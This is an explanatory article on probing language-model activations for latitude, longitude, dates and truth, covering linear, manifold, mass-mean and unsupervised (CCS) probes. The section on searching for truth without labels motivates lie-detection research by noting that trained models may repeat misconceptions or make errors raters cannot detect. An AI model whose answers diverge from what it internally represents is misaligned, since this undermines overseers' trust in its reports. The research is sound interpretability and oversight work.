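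To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time and tested the probe on places in it. If the network stores only separate country features, a probe trained without Swedish places has no weight for "is in Sweden" and can't locate Stockholm. But the probe should place Swedish towns roughly correctly if the network stores latitude along a direction of its own. They did the same with US states, boroughs of New York, centuries, decades and years. In a second test they held out a whole type of name, such as all natural places, because a network might store the latitudes of cities and lakes along unrelated directions. The figures below are average proximity errors for Llama-2-70B. The two "included" columns differ because they average over different groups of names.

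| Dataset | Block | Block included | Block held out | Type included | Type held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Artworks | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
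| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Holding out a country from the probe's training data more than doubles the proximity error, from 0.071 to 0.164. Gurnee and Tegmark compare this with the 0.5 of a random prediction, which is an easy baseline to beat. A probe that had no information about Sweden would probably put Swedish places near the middle of its training data, which is a better guess than a random point. For towns evenly spaced along a line, a probe that places all the others correctly but always predicts the midpoint for the target has an average error of 0.375, and the error would be lower on a two-dimensional map. The error for countries is comfortably below 0.375, but the error for New York's boroughs is not.

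Gurnee and Tegmark found that the probe usually placed held-out countries in the right direction from the centre of the map but in the wrong location. They take this as weak evidence that the network has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They also say that broader group features could explain the result. For example, a feature for "is in Scandinavia" could lead the probe to place Sweden somewhere near Norway, north of the average place, even if the network didn't represent latitude.

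Date probes generalize much better. Leaving a whole century of historical figures out of the training data raises the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, so the probe can't be relying on a separate feature for each century. It could still be relying on overlapping features for periods that cross century boundaries, such as the Renaissance or the Ottoman Empire.

Most probes also worked on types of name they had not been trained on. The main exception was artworks, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the predicted order of the works stayed close to the true order. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the larger error to the different typical dates of songs, films and books in their data, which lead a probe trained without books to misdate them all by a similar amount.

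As a further check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on only the first few principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. This cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. With few components the probes already ranked places and dates fairly well, but R² rose more slowly as components were added. They took this gap as another sign that the probe needs many weights only to convert the network's coordinates into degrees or years. A probe with a dozen inputs can't have a separate weight for each of nearly 200 countries, but it could still build a rough map from a handful of features for continents and large regions.

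"Language Models Represent Space and Time" conjectures a structure between country features and true coordinates. The network would have a mesh of reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and cities, and represent each place as a mixture of the nearest ones. Lyon might be 45% Paris and 55% Marseille. A linear probe that has learned the latitudes of those two cities would then give 0.45 × 48.9 + 0.55 × 43.3 = 45.8 degrees, which is about Lyon's actual latitude. If this is right, the network has an internal geometry, because the mixtures reflect which places are near each other, but no single direction has to mean "north".

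### Looking for features other than latitude

An ordinary probe can only confirm or reject the quantity that the researcher has chosen. If a network separated the coasts of the United States from the interior very clearly, a probe for latitude would never reveal it. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, describes a method, the Manifold Probe, that chooses the quantity and the probe's weights together. For places with coordinates zᵢ and activations xᵢ, it looks for a function f of position, weights w and an offset b that minimise

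Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f)

The first two terms are those of ridge regression, except that f(zᵢ) has replaced the latitude. J(f) measures how sharply f bends, and this penalty keeps the method from picking a very irregular function that happens to fit. f must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, because otherwise setting it to zero everywhere would make the error vanish. After finding the best function, the method finds the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second regression then finds the direction uₖ along which the activations change with each function fₖ. The sum u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … gives a point in activation space for every position z. As z varies, these points trace a manifold, which is a curve for dates and a surface for places.

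Modell applied this to Llama-2-7B and two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, which contained 29,503 artworks and 17,381 US places after filtering. For artworks, the function that the activations encoded best was very close to the release year, so release year was a good choice of label. For US places, the best function had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude, and three functions stood well above the rest at every layer. This pattern suggests some structure on the scale of the whole country, since dozens of equally strong, unrelated features for states would not obviously produce it.

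He then rotated the first 32 functions for places so that each would be close to zero nearly everywhere and large in a few spots. Many of the rotated functions corresponded to individual US states. Rotating the first five functions for dates in the same way roughly separated the decades. This rotation favours functions that look like regions, so it somewhat exaggerates the patchwork. Still, a probe can evidently recover both a place's state and its approximate location, and both would be expected if Gurnee and Tegmark's mesh conjecture is right.

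Modell also tested whether the model uses the curve for dates. For 1,400 songs, films and books, he added 100 times the curve's point for a target year to the activation for the last token of the title, then measured how likely the model was to give a release year within two years of the target. The change worked best around layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. Its effect fell sharply after layer 15 and disappeared from about layer 20 on. The model remained almost as likely to answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. Gurnee and Tegmark had earlier changed single neurons that track dates or places. Modell didn't repeat his experiment with the surface for places, so that surface's role in the model's answers is less clear.

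### Longitude as a line or a circle

Longitude, unlike latitude, is circular. Someone who travels east from Tokyo crosses the 180th meridian, where longitude jumps from 180 to −180, and eventually reaches New York. A network that had learned the shape of the Earth might therefore arrange longitudes in a circle, as language models do with the months of the year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circular arrangement of months to how often words occur together.

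The high world scores in Gurnee and Tegmark's study don't rule out the possibility that the network stores longitude as a position on a circle. If it stored longitude only that way, and places were evenly spread around the globe, the best linear probe for longitude in degrees would reach an R² of about 0.61. But few real places lie near the 180th meridian, where such a probe's errors are largest, so its R² could be considerably higher.

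Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked at the question from outside the network. They used embeddings, the single list of numbers that some commercial models return for a whole piece of text. To make an axis for longitude, they subtracted the embeddings of places at one extreme from those of places at the other, and then ranked all places by how well their embeddings lined up with the result. There is no probe to train, so there is little room for memorising. On a list of famous sites, a Google embedding model put about 90% of pairs in the right order by longitude and 81% by latitude. (These percentages follow from the rank correlations that they report, 0.795 and 0.615.)

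They then took well-known towns and cities from Gurnee and Tegmark's world list and divided the globe into three arcs. The model correctly ordered 89% of pairs between Manhattan and Budapest, 73% between Budapest and Tokyo, and 92% between Tokyo and Manhattan, the arc that crosses the 180th meridian. A single straight scale of longitude from −180 to 180 can't account for the 92%, because on that scale Europe lies between Tokyo and Manhattan, and Los Angeles comes after Manhattan instead of before it.

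Some of the 92% is easy to get because the text for each city included its country, as in "Manhattan, United States". Just separating Asia and the Pacific from the Americas would put about 75% of pairs in order if the arc had equal numbers of cities on both sides. The rest must come from order within the two groups. But cities can be in order along each of the three arcs without all lying on one circle, and Feuerstein and colleagues claim only that the model "may be capturing" a circle. They are working on a version of the method that fits a circle directly.

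### Newer models

Llama-2 and Pythia date from 2023, and much more capable models have since replaced them. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study, with all six datasets, on a model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest thing to a replication, *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) probed seven open models, including Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5-Air, for the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences such as "the closest constellation to X is". They fitted a linear regression from the first eight principal components to a point on a sphere, leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position from the others.

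In six of the seven models, R² reached 0.65 to 0.85 at the best layers, and the median error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, though it evidently has the information. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it for coordinates and let it reason first, it located over 70% of the objects to within one degree. The other models also give coordinates far more accurately than probes can recover them from activations, so it's unclear what the models use the sphere for.

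Berdnikov and Liokumovich checked whether the probe might be reading a flat star chart instead of a sphere. A flat chart cuts the sky along a seam, so neighbouring stars on either side of the seam are far apart on the chart. They estimated how much each coordinate of the two models contributed to the distances between activations, and found that the coordinate with the seam contributed nothing. This is better evidence for a closed shape than the test with three arcs, although it concerns the sky rather than the Earth.

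Leaving out one object at a time is a much weaker test than leaving out a country. A probe tested on Betelgeuse has already been trained on Orion and Rigel, so a feature for "belongs to Orion" would help it a great deal. Using only eight components limits this help, since there isn't room for a separate feature for each of the 88 constellations. The result also depends on the wording: with general sentences such as "X was first observed by", the first eight components held almost no information about position. Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for the location made hardly any difference, but their probes used every entry of the activation, which can contain a signal that isn't among the strongest.

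Researchers have also used ridge probes to read location from networks that process images. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the 10% of activation entries with the largest probe weights were enough to reach 90% of the best score on two Qwen2.5-VL models. Location can therefore be read from a fairly small part of the activation in at least some models from 2025.

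Gurnee and Tegmark expected that larger models might eventually develop detailed maps of single cities. The evidence so far, which comes from what newer models write, is not encouraging. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave three models coordinates in Los Angeles and London and compared their descriptions with real ones from Airbnb listings. Without further training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B scored worse than descriptions picked at random from other listings, and Gemma-4-12B scored only slightly better. The random descriptions had the advantage of being written in the style of a listing, and these are fairly small models. But larger models have trouble with fine detail too. *GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models on matching coordinates to places. The best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, got the country right 96.5% of the time and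 the city 23% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1% and 12.9%.

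## Probing language models for truth with labelled statements

A probe for truth has only two possible answers, so it can succeed for the wrong reason more easily than a probe for latitude, which has to get thousands of different numbers roughly right. Any feature that is more common in the true training statements than in the false ones will produce a good score. Much of the work since 2023 has gone into finding such features and building datasets that rule them out.

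### A classifier tested on new topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model should represent whether a sentence is true because this helps it predict what comes next. For example, a writer is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by explaining that this is an old misconception, but is more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" with something about the other planets.

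To test this, they assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran the statements through OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, two models with about 7 billion weights each, and recorded the activation for the last word. They then trained a nonlinear classifier with three hidden layers on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth.

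The classifier was right 83% of the time on average when it used the middle layer of Llama-2, ranging from 69% for statements about elements to 92% for statements about cities. It was right 71% of the time when it used the best layer of OPT. The same kind of classifier was right only 54% of the time when it used sentence embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller language model. OPT itself was also right 54% of the time when it was given a few labelled examples and then asked directly.

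The probability a model assigns to a sentence is a poor substitute for such a classifier. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", probably because the first sentence is shorter and common in its training data. The classifier, on a scale where 1 means true, gave the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. It was right at most 64% of the time, and it labelled about 70% of the sentences true when 49% were. Azaria and Mitchell suspected it might be labelling any plausible-sounding sentence true. Moving the cut-off raised the best accuracy to 71%.

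### Adding "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers, and got similar results on new topics. They then tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
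|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | other topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Facts, negated | other topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Facts, negated | all topics, plus negated companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | other topics | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Companies, negated | other topics | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Companies, negated | all topics, plus negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

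A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negated statement exactly when it was wrong about the original. For facts at layer 52, its accuracy on negated statements would be about 19%. The actual accuracy was 37%, between that figure and the 50% expected from guessing, so the word "not" had some effect on the probe's score but usually not enough to reverse its true-or-false judgment.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. Even training on the affirmative version of every test statement, plus negated statements from one other topic, raised accuracy only to between 53% and 63%. They expected more varied training data to help, but worried that a probe trained on labels can always learn a feature that correlates with truth only in its training data.

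### Template statements and their opposites

If a probe fails on an obscure claim, the model may not have learned the fact, or the probe may not have found how the model represents truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to rule out the first explanation by using simple, uncontroversial statements about facts their models had almost certainly learned. The statements in each dataset followed the same template, so they differed little except in whether they were true. The datasets differed a lot in topic and structure.

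| Dataset | Example | Statements | Correlation of truth with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | 1,496 | 0.85 |
| Cities, negated | The city of Denver is not in Vietnam. | 1,496 | −0.63 |
| Translations | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | 354 | 0.95 |
| Translations, negated | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | 354 | −0.89 |
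| Larger | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | 1,980 | |
| Smaller | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | 1,980 | |

They also joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or", and used three messier collections from earlier work as extra tests. In the city data, they chose false countries in proportion to how often each one appeared in the true statements. Otherwise a probe might have learned, for example, that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

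The last column gives the correlation between a statement's truth and the log of the probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation is strong for affirmative statements, so a probe that tracked only the probability of the text would look like a truth probe. For negated statements, the correlation reverses. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns a higher probability to "France" than to any other country, although "France" makes the statement false. A probe that tracked probability would therefore do worse than chance on negated statements.

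As a further control, Marks and Tegmark used an older model, LLaMA-13B, to generate 10,000 passages containing no true or false claims. Each passage ended in either the most probable token or the 100th most probable. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Truth probes that also work on those datasets must therefore be using something other than how probable the text is. The control is less informative about narrower kinds of plausibility, such as whether a city and a country are often mentioned together.

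### The mass-mean probe

Researchers usually fit a yes-or-no linear probe with logistic regression, which looks for the weights that best separate the training examples. Marks and Tegmark point out that these weights may not lie along the direction in which the network encodes truth. This happens when the network stores another feature, which varies independently of truth, along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the truth direction.

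Suppose the truth direction is t = (1, 0) and the other feature's direction is f = (1, 1). Each activation is τt + sf, where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is the value of the other feature.

| Statement | τ | s | Activation | First entry | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
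| D | −1 | −2 | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |
| E | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| F | −1 | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

Logistic regression ends up with the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Here that direction is (1, −1), which scores each statement by its first entry minus its second. It classifies all six statements correctly but lies 45 degrees from the truth direction.

The mass-mean probe instead takes the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones:

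θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

If the other feature has the same average value s̄ for true and false statements, then μ⁺ = t + s̄f and μ⁻ = −t + s̄f. The f terms cancel when we subtract, so θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2t. In the example, θ = (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), which points along the truth direction. However, it is a worse classifier because it misclassifies A and F.

The direction (1, −1) is clearly better for classifying more statements like these, because the other feature has no effect on its score. But it is misleading for changing the network's activations, because (1, −1) = 2t − f, so adding it to an activation makes the statement "truer" but also lowers the other feature. In Marks and Tegmark's interventions, mass-mean directions usually changed the models' answers more than logistic regression directions did.

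The mass-mean probe can also be corrected for classification by using the formula

p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each group's average. Σ describes how the activations scatter for reasons other than truth. In the example, all of that scatter lies along f, so Σ has no inverse. With a little random noise of variance ε in each entry, Σ⁻¹θ is proportional to (8/3 + ε, −8/3), which is nearly the (1, −1) of logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark prove that the two directions coincide if there is unlimited data and both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance. They apply the correction only to test statements from the training dataset, because the other features may vary differently elsewhere.

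The derivation assumes that the other feature has the same average for true and false statements. If the average is higher for true statements, the mass-mean direction includes some of that feature. This happens when a probe trains only on affirmative statements about cities, because the true ones always pair a city with a country closely associated with it.

### Transfer from numbers to Spanish

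Marks and Tegmark mostly used the activation for the full stop at the end of each statement, because swapping activations there changed the models' true-or-false answers. They first plotted these activations along the two directions of greatest variation, which were chosen without using the labels. In Llama-2-13B and 70B, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups within each dataset.

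In the 7B model, statements comparing numbers clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction for both kinds of statement.

A simple model can account for the change. Suppose that the network has a truth direction t and another direction c for "the first number is larger". A true "larger than" statement is positive on both directions and a false one is negative on both, so the difference between their averages is 2(t + c). For "smaller than", the true statements are those in which the first number is not larger, and the difference is 2(t − c). Whether these two differences point the same way depends on their dot product, which is proportional to

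(t + c)·(t − c) = |t|² − |c|²

If c is longer than t, the groups separate in roughly opposite directions, and if t is longer, in roughly the same direction. If they are equally long, the directions are perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark found all three cases for cities and negated cities at different layers of the 13B model. The directions were opposite in early layers, perpendicular in somewhat later ones, and eventually aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association", which correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones, and that a more abstract feature becomes stronger in later layers.

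A probe should therefore train on statements together with their opposites. If both kinds are equally common, the mass-mean direction is the average of 2(t + c) and 2(t − c), which is 2t. The results support this. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved accuracy mainly on negated statements about translations. Adding "smaller than" statements about numbers to "larger than" ones improved accuracy on other topics too, although neither dataset contains the word "not".

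In the 13B and 70B models, every type of probe trained on both kinds of number comparison was more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. This is impressive because the two topics have little in common. But truth and probability are most closely correlated in the dataset of affirmative translations, so this is the easiest test for a probe that tracks plausibility. Results on negated statements are better evidence that the probes track truth.

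The mass-mean probes were less accurate than the others on the 7B model but about as accurate on the larger ones. On the 70B model, though, mass-mean probes trained on cities and negated cities did poorly, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why.

### Truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the failure on negated statements into an explicit model. They call a statement's being affirmative or negated its polarity, and they approximate each activation as

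a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and p is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones. Least squares gives both directions from labelled statements.

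In this model, a mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P. By the same calculation as for the number comparisons, its success on negated statements depends on |t_G|² − |t_P|², so it works on them only if t_G is longer than t_P. If t_P is longer, the probe will be right about them less than half of the time, which may also explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results.

Bürger and colleagues ran their tests mainly on layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using six topics. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that always ranks false statements higher. The AUROC along t_G was 0.98 for affirmative and negated statements together. The AUROC along t_P, measured on topics left out of training, was close to 1 for affirmative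 statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

They also looked for further truth directions by averaging the activations for true and false statements separately in each dataset, to remove variation unrelated to truth, and computing the principal components of the averages. The first two components explained more than 60% of the remaining variation and almost matched t_G and t_P. Adding German statements or statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a prominent third component. But the first two components explained only about 10% of the variation in the original activations, so truth is a small part of what the layer encodes about a sentence.

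After both directions were removed from the activations, true and false statements about cities were still linearly separable, but the new direction that separated them did not generalize to other topics. Some features seem to correlate with truth only within one topic. A probe trained on one topic can rely on these features, which is a good reason to hold out whole topics for testing.

Bürger and colleagues then built a classifier that uses both t_G and the direction separating affirmative from negated statements, so it can apply a different cut-off to each kind of statement. The table shows accuracy on topics left out of training.

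| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.6% |
| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 93.9% |
| Mass-mean probe | 92.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels | 84.8% |

Ordinary logistic regression did as well as the new classifier when trained on both affirmative and negated statements, although the new classifier did better on statements with "and" or "or". The two-direction model is therefore most useful for explaining why earlier probes failed. The researchers found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2 models. They describe two as the minimum number of truth directions because other kinds of statement might reveal more.

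### Layer, task and instruction

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the test of negation at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model in the 2024 study. From layer 4 on, linear probes trained on city statements were almost perfect on new city statements. But at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated city statements was near 0, so they ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both the original and negated statements.

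The lengths of t_G and t_P change across the layers in a way that fits this. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. After that, t_G became dominant and t_P faded. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing. Bürger and colleagues had chosen the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart within several datasets, which may favour a layer where both directions are strong.

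The choice of layer doesn't obviously explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since their probes failed in the last nine layers of a 60-layer model. They used an older model, less uniform sentences and a nonlinear probe, and they probed the last word instead of the full stop. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

Poulis and colleagues also varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. Their simplest city task requires recalling one fact, and harder ones require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The arithmetic tasks use one, two or three operations, as in (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, which uses three. Truth was linearly readable in early to middle layers for statements that depend on one or two facts, but only in later layers for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists.

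Transfer between easy and hard tasks was uneven. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city tasks, despite the different subject matter. But a probe trained to check statements about two cities got only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on those lists. Probes trained on two-operation sums stayed below 0.65 on three-operation ones.

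These failures have several possible causes. The model may have no common truth direction for easy and hard statements, or it may not have computed the answer by the full stop. Poulis and colleagues did not check how well the model answers the questions. They argue that the five-city statements can't be too hard for it, since a probe trained on them does fairly well, but three-operation sums may be too hard. The harder statements in their data are also longer, which could contribute to the failures. All four models they tested have fewer than 10 billion weights, and Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions line up better in larger models.

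The researchers then put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new truth direction was nearly perpendicular to the old one. Different wordings of the question gave very similar directions. With a question, probes trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 1.0 on simple city tasks, and those trained on two-operation sums had 0.96. These probes may be detecting the upcoming reply rather than truth, because the network's activation after "Answer:" may mainly encode whether it is about to produce "yes" or "no". That signal would be the same for sums and cities, regardless of how the network processes a statement without a question.

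Poulis and colleagues mention two other studies relevant to how far a truth direction generalises. Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on a single task transferred poorly, but that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. Ying and colleagues found that transfer depended on whether the statements were empirical, logical or fictional.

### Truth directions in context

In ordinary use, a statement given to a model usually comes with other text, such as an encyclopedia article or a document that contradicts what the model learned in training. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how such text changes the separation between true and false. They gave four models of 3 to 12 billion weights a statement and told them either to support it or to refute it. For each statement, they subtracted the activation just before the false reply from the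 activation just before the true reply, and called the result the truth vector. They computed this vector with and without context, then measured the angle between the two versions and the ratio of their squared lengths.

In early layers the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B they started to converge at about layer 9 and were closest near layer 15. In the two smaller models this happened later. In the last layers the angle either levelled off or grew again, and it was never zero. Text that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the vector more than text that agreed with it. In Llama's final layer, contradictory text turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did.

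Context also tended to stretch the vector. In Llama's final layer, the ratio of squared lengths was significantly above 1 on seven of eight datasets, reaching at most 1.34, which means a vector about 16% longer. Results for the other models were mixed, with ratios as low as 0.85 in Mistral. In the two larger models, relevant text differed from random text mainly in how far it turned the vector, while in the two smaller ones it differed mainly in how much it stretched the vector. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that small models have less room for separate directions, but with only four models, each from a different family, the difference may not be due to size.

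These measurements probably do not concern truth. For a true statement, the truth vector is the "support" activation minus the "refute" activation, and for a false one it is the reverse. Swapping all the true and false labels would therefore reverse every vector, but the angle between the vectors with and without context, and the ratio of their lengths, would stay the same. Neither measure depends on which statements are true. They measure how context changes the difference between preparing to support a claim and preparing to refute it. A more direct test would apply a probe trained on plain statements to the same statements after a premise. Schouten and colleagues did something close to this and, according to Poulis and colleagues, found that adding a premise can change whether the probe classifies a statement as true.

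### True, widely believed or verifiable

Even a probe that worked for every topic, layer and polarity might not be a probe for truth. True statements like "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" or "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" can differ from false ones in other ways. Nearly everyone who has an opinion on a true statement of this kind accepts it, and anyone can check it in a reference work or by counting. If the true statements in the training data are also exactly the widely believed and verifiable ones, no method of fitting a probe can separate these properties. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't distinguish them, or distinguish truth from what educated people believe.

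The steps that make labels reliable also tend to make it harder to distinguish truth from common belief. Marks and Tegmark kept only cities with more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries, and in one of their messier test sets they dropped claims on which human judges had disagreed. Azaria and Mitchell built their set of scientific facts by asking ChatGPT for facts "that are well known to humans". Each choice removes disputed or obscure statements, which are the ones where common belief could differ from the truth.

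A yes-or-no probe also has to label every statement true or false, even those the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing probes rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes. More classes can help with statements that the model represents as neither clearly true nor clearly false, but they don't separate truth from common belief if the two coincide in the training data.

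Popular misconceptions would be a better test. Many people believe the false claim that humans use only 10% of their brains, which a probe for common belief should accept and a probe for truth should reject. The test works only if the model has learned that the claim is false. If a probe accepts the claim, it may be tracking common belief, or it may be correctly detecting that the model has learned the misconception. Researchers need separate evidence of what the model has learned to tell which is happening, and this evidence is harder to get for claims that people disagree about more.

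## Searching for truth without labels

A supervised probe for truth learns from statements that people have labelled true or false, so it can pick up the labellers' mistakes. It also can't be trained directly on questions that people can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels.

Burns and colleagues were worried about how developers train language models. A model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to produce highly rated answers may make errors that the raters can't detect. Burns adds in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, that people can't assess the complicated claims a superhuman system might make. A model may still represent internally whether a claim is true,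 because this is useful for many tasks. If so, researchers might be able to find the representation from its logical properties instead of from labeled examples. Burns and colleagues used the property that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts with a list of yes-no questions without answers. It turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run both versions through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.

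These two activations differ because one version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version's activation, and do the same separately for the "No" versions. Suppose that an activation had a single entry, and that ending in "Yes" added 5 to it, being true added 1, and being false subtracted 1.

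| Question | "Yes" version | "No" version | "Yes" minus average | "No" minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 6 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Without the subtraction, a probe could be perfectly consistent by giving every "Yes" version a probability near 1 and every "No" version a probability near 0, regardless of which was true. After the subtraction, only the difference between true and false remains.

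CCS then fits a linear probe, p = σ(θ·h + b), where h is the activation after the subtraction and σ turns a score into a probability. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, CCS chooses θ and b to minimise the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when at least one of them is 0.

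| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows why consistency is not enough: a probe that always outputs 0.5 is consistent but does not separate true statements from false ones. Confidence is not enough either, because a probe could confidently label every statement false, as in the fourth row.

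To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This gives 0.85 in the first row and 0.15 in the second, so the two rows have the same loss but opposite answers. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and kept the better one, which requires labels. (With 400 test questions, coin tosses would get about 52% this way.) They also describe a way to identify the groups without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, exactly one of them is true, so the claim that both are true must be false. Whichever group the probe puts this claim in is the false one. In practice, researchers tend to use labels for this step. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when models make things up, includes CCS and uses labelled training data to decide which group is which.

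### Results on six models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review is positive, identifying the topic of a text, choosing the more plausible ending to a story and answering questions about a passage. Most datasets had 1,000 questions, with both answers equally common. The researchers fitted CCS on 60% of the questions.

The researchers mainly compared their method with the models' own answers. Because models often favour one answer whatever the question, they shifted the cut-off so that each model gave both answers equally often. They call this calibrated zero-shot. As an upper limit, they used logistic regression trained with labels.

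| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
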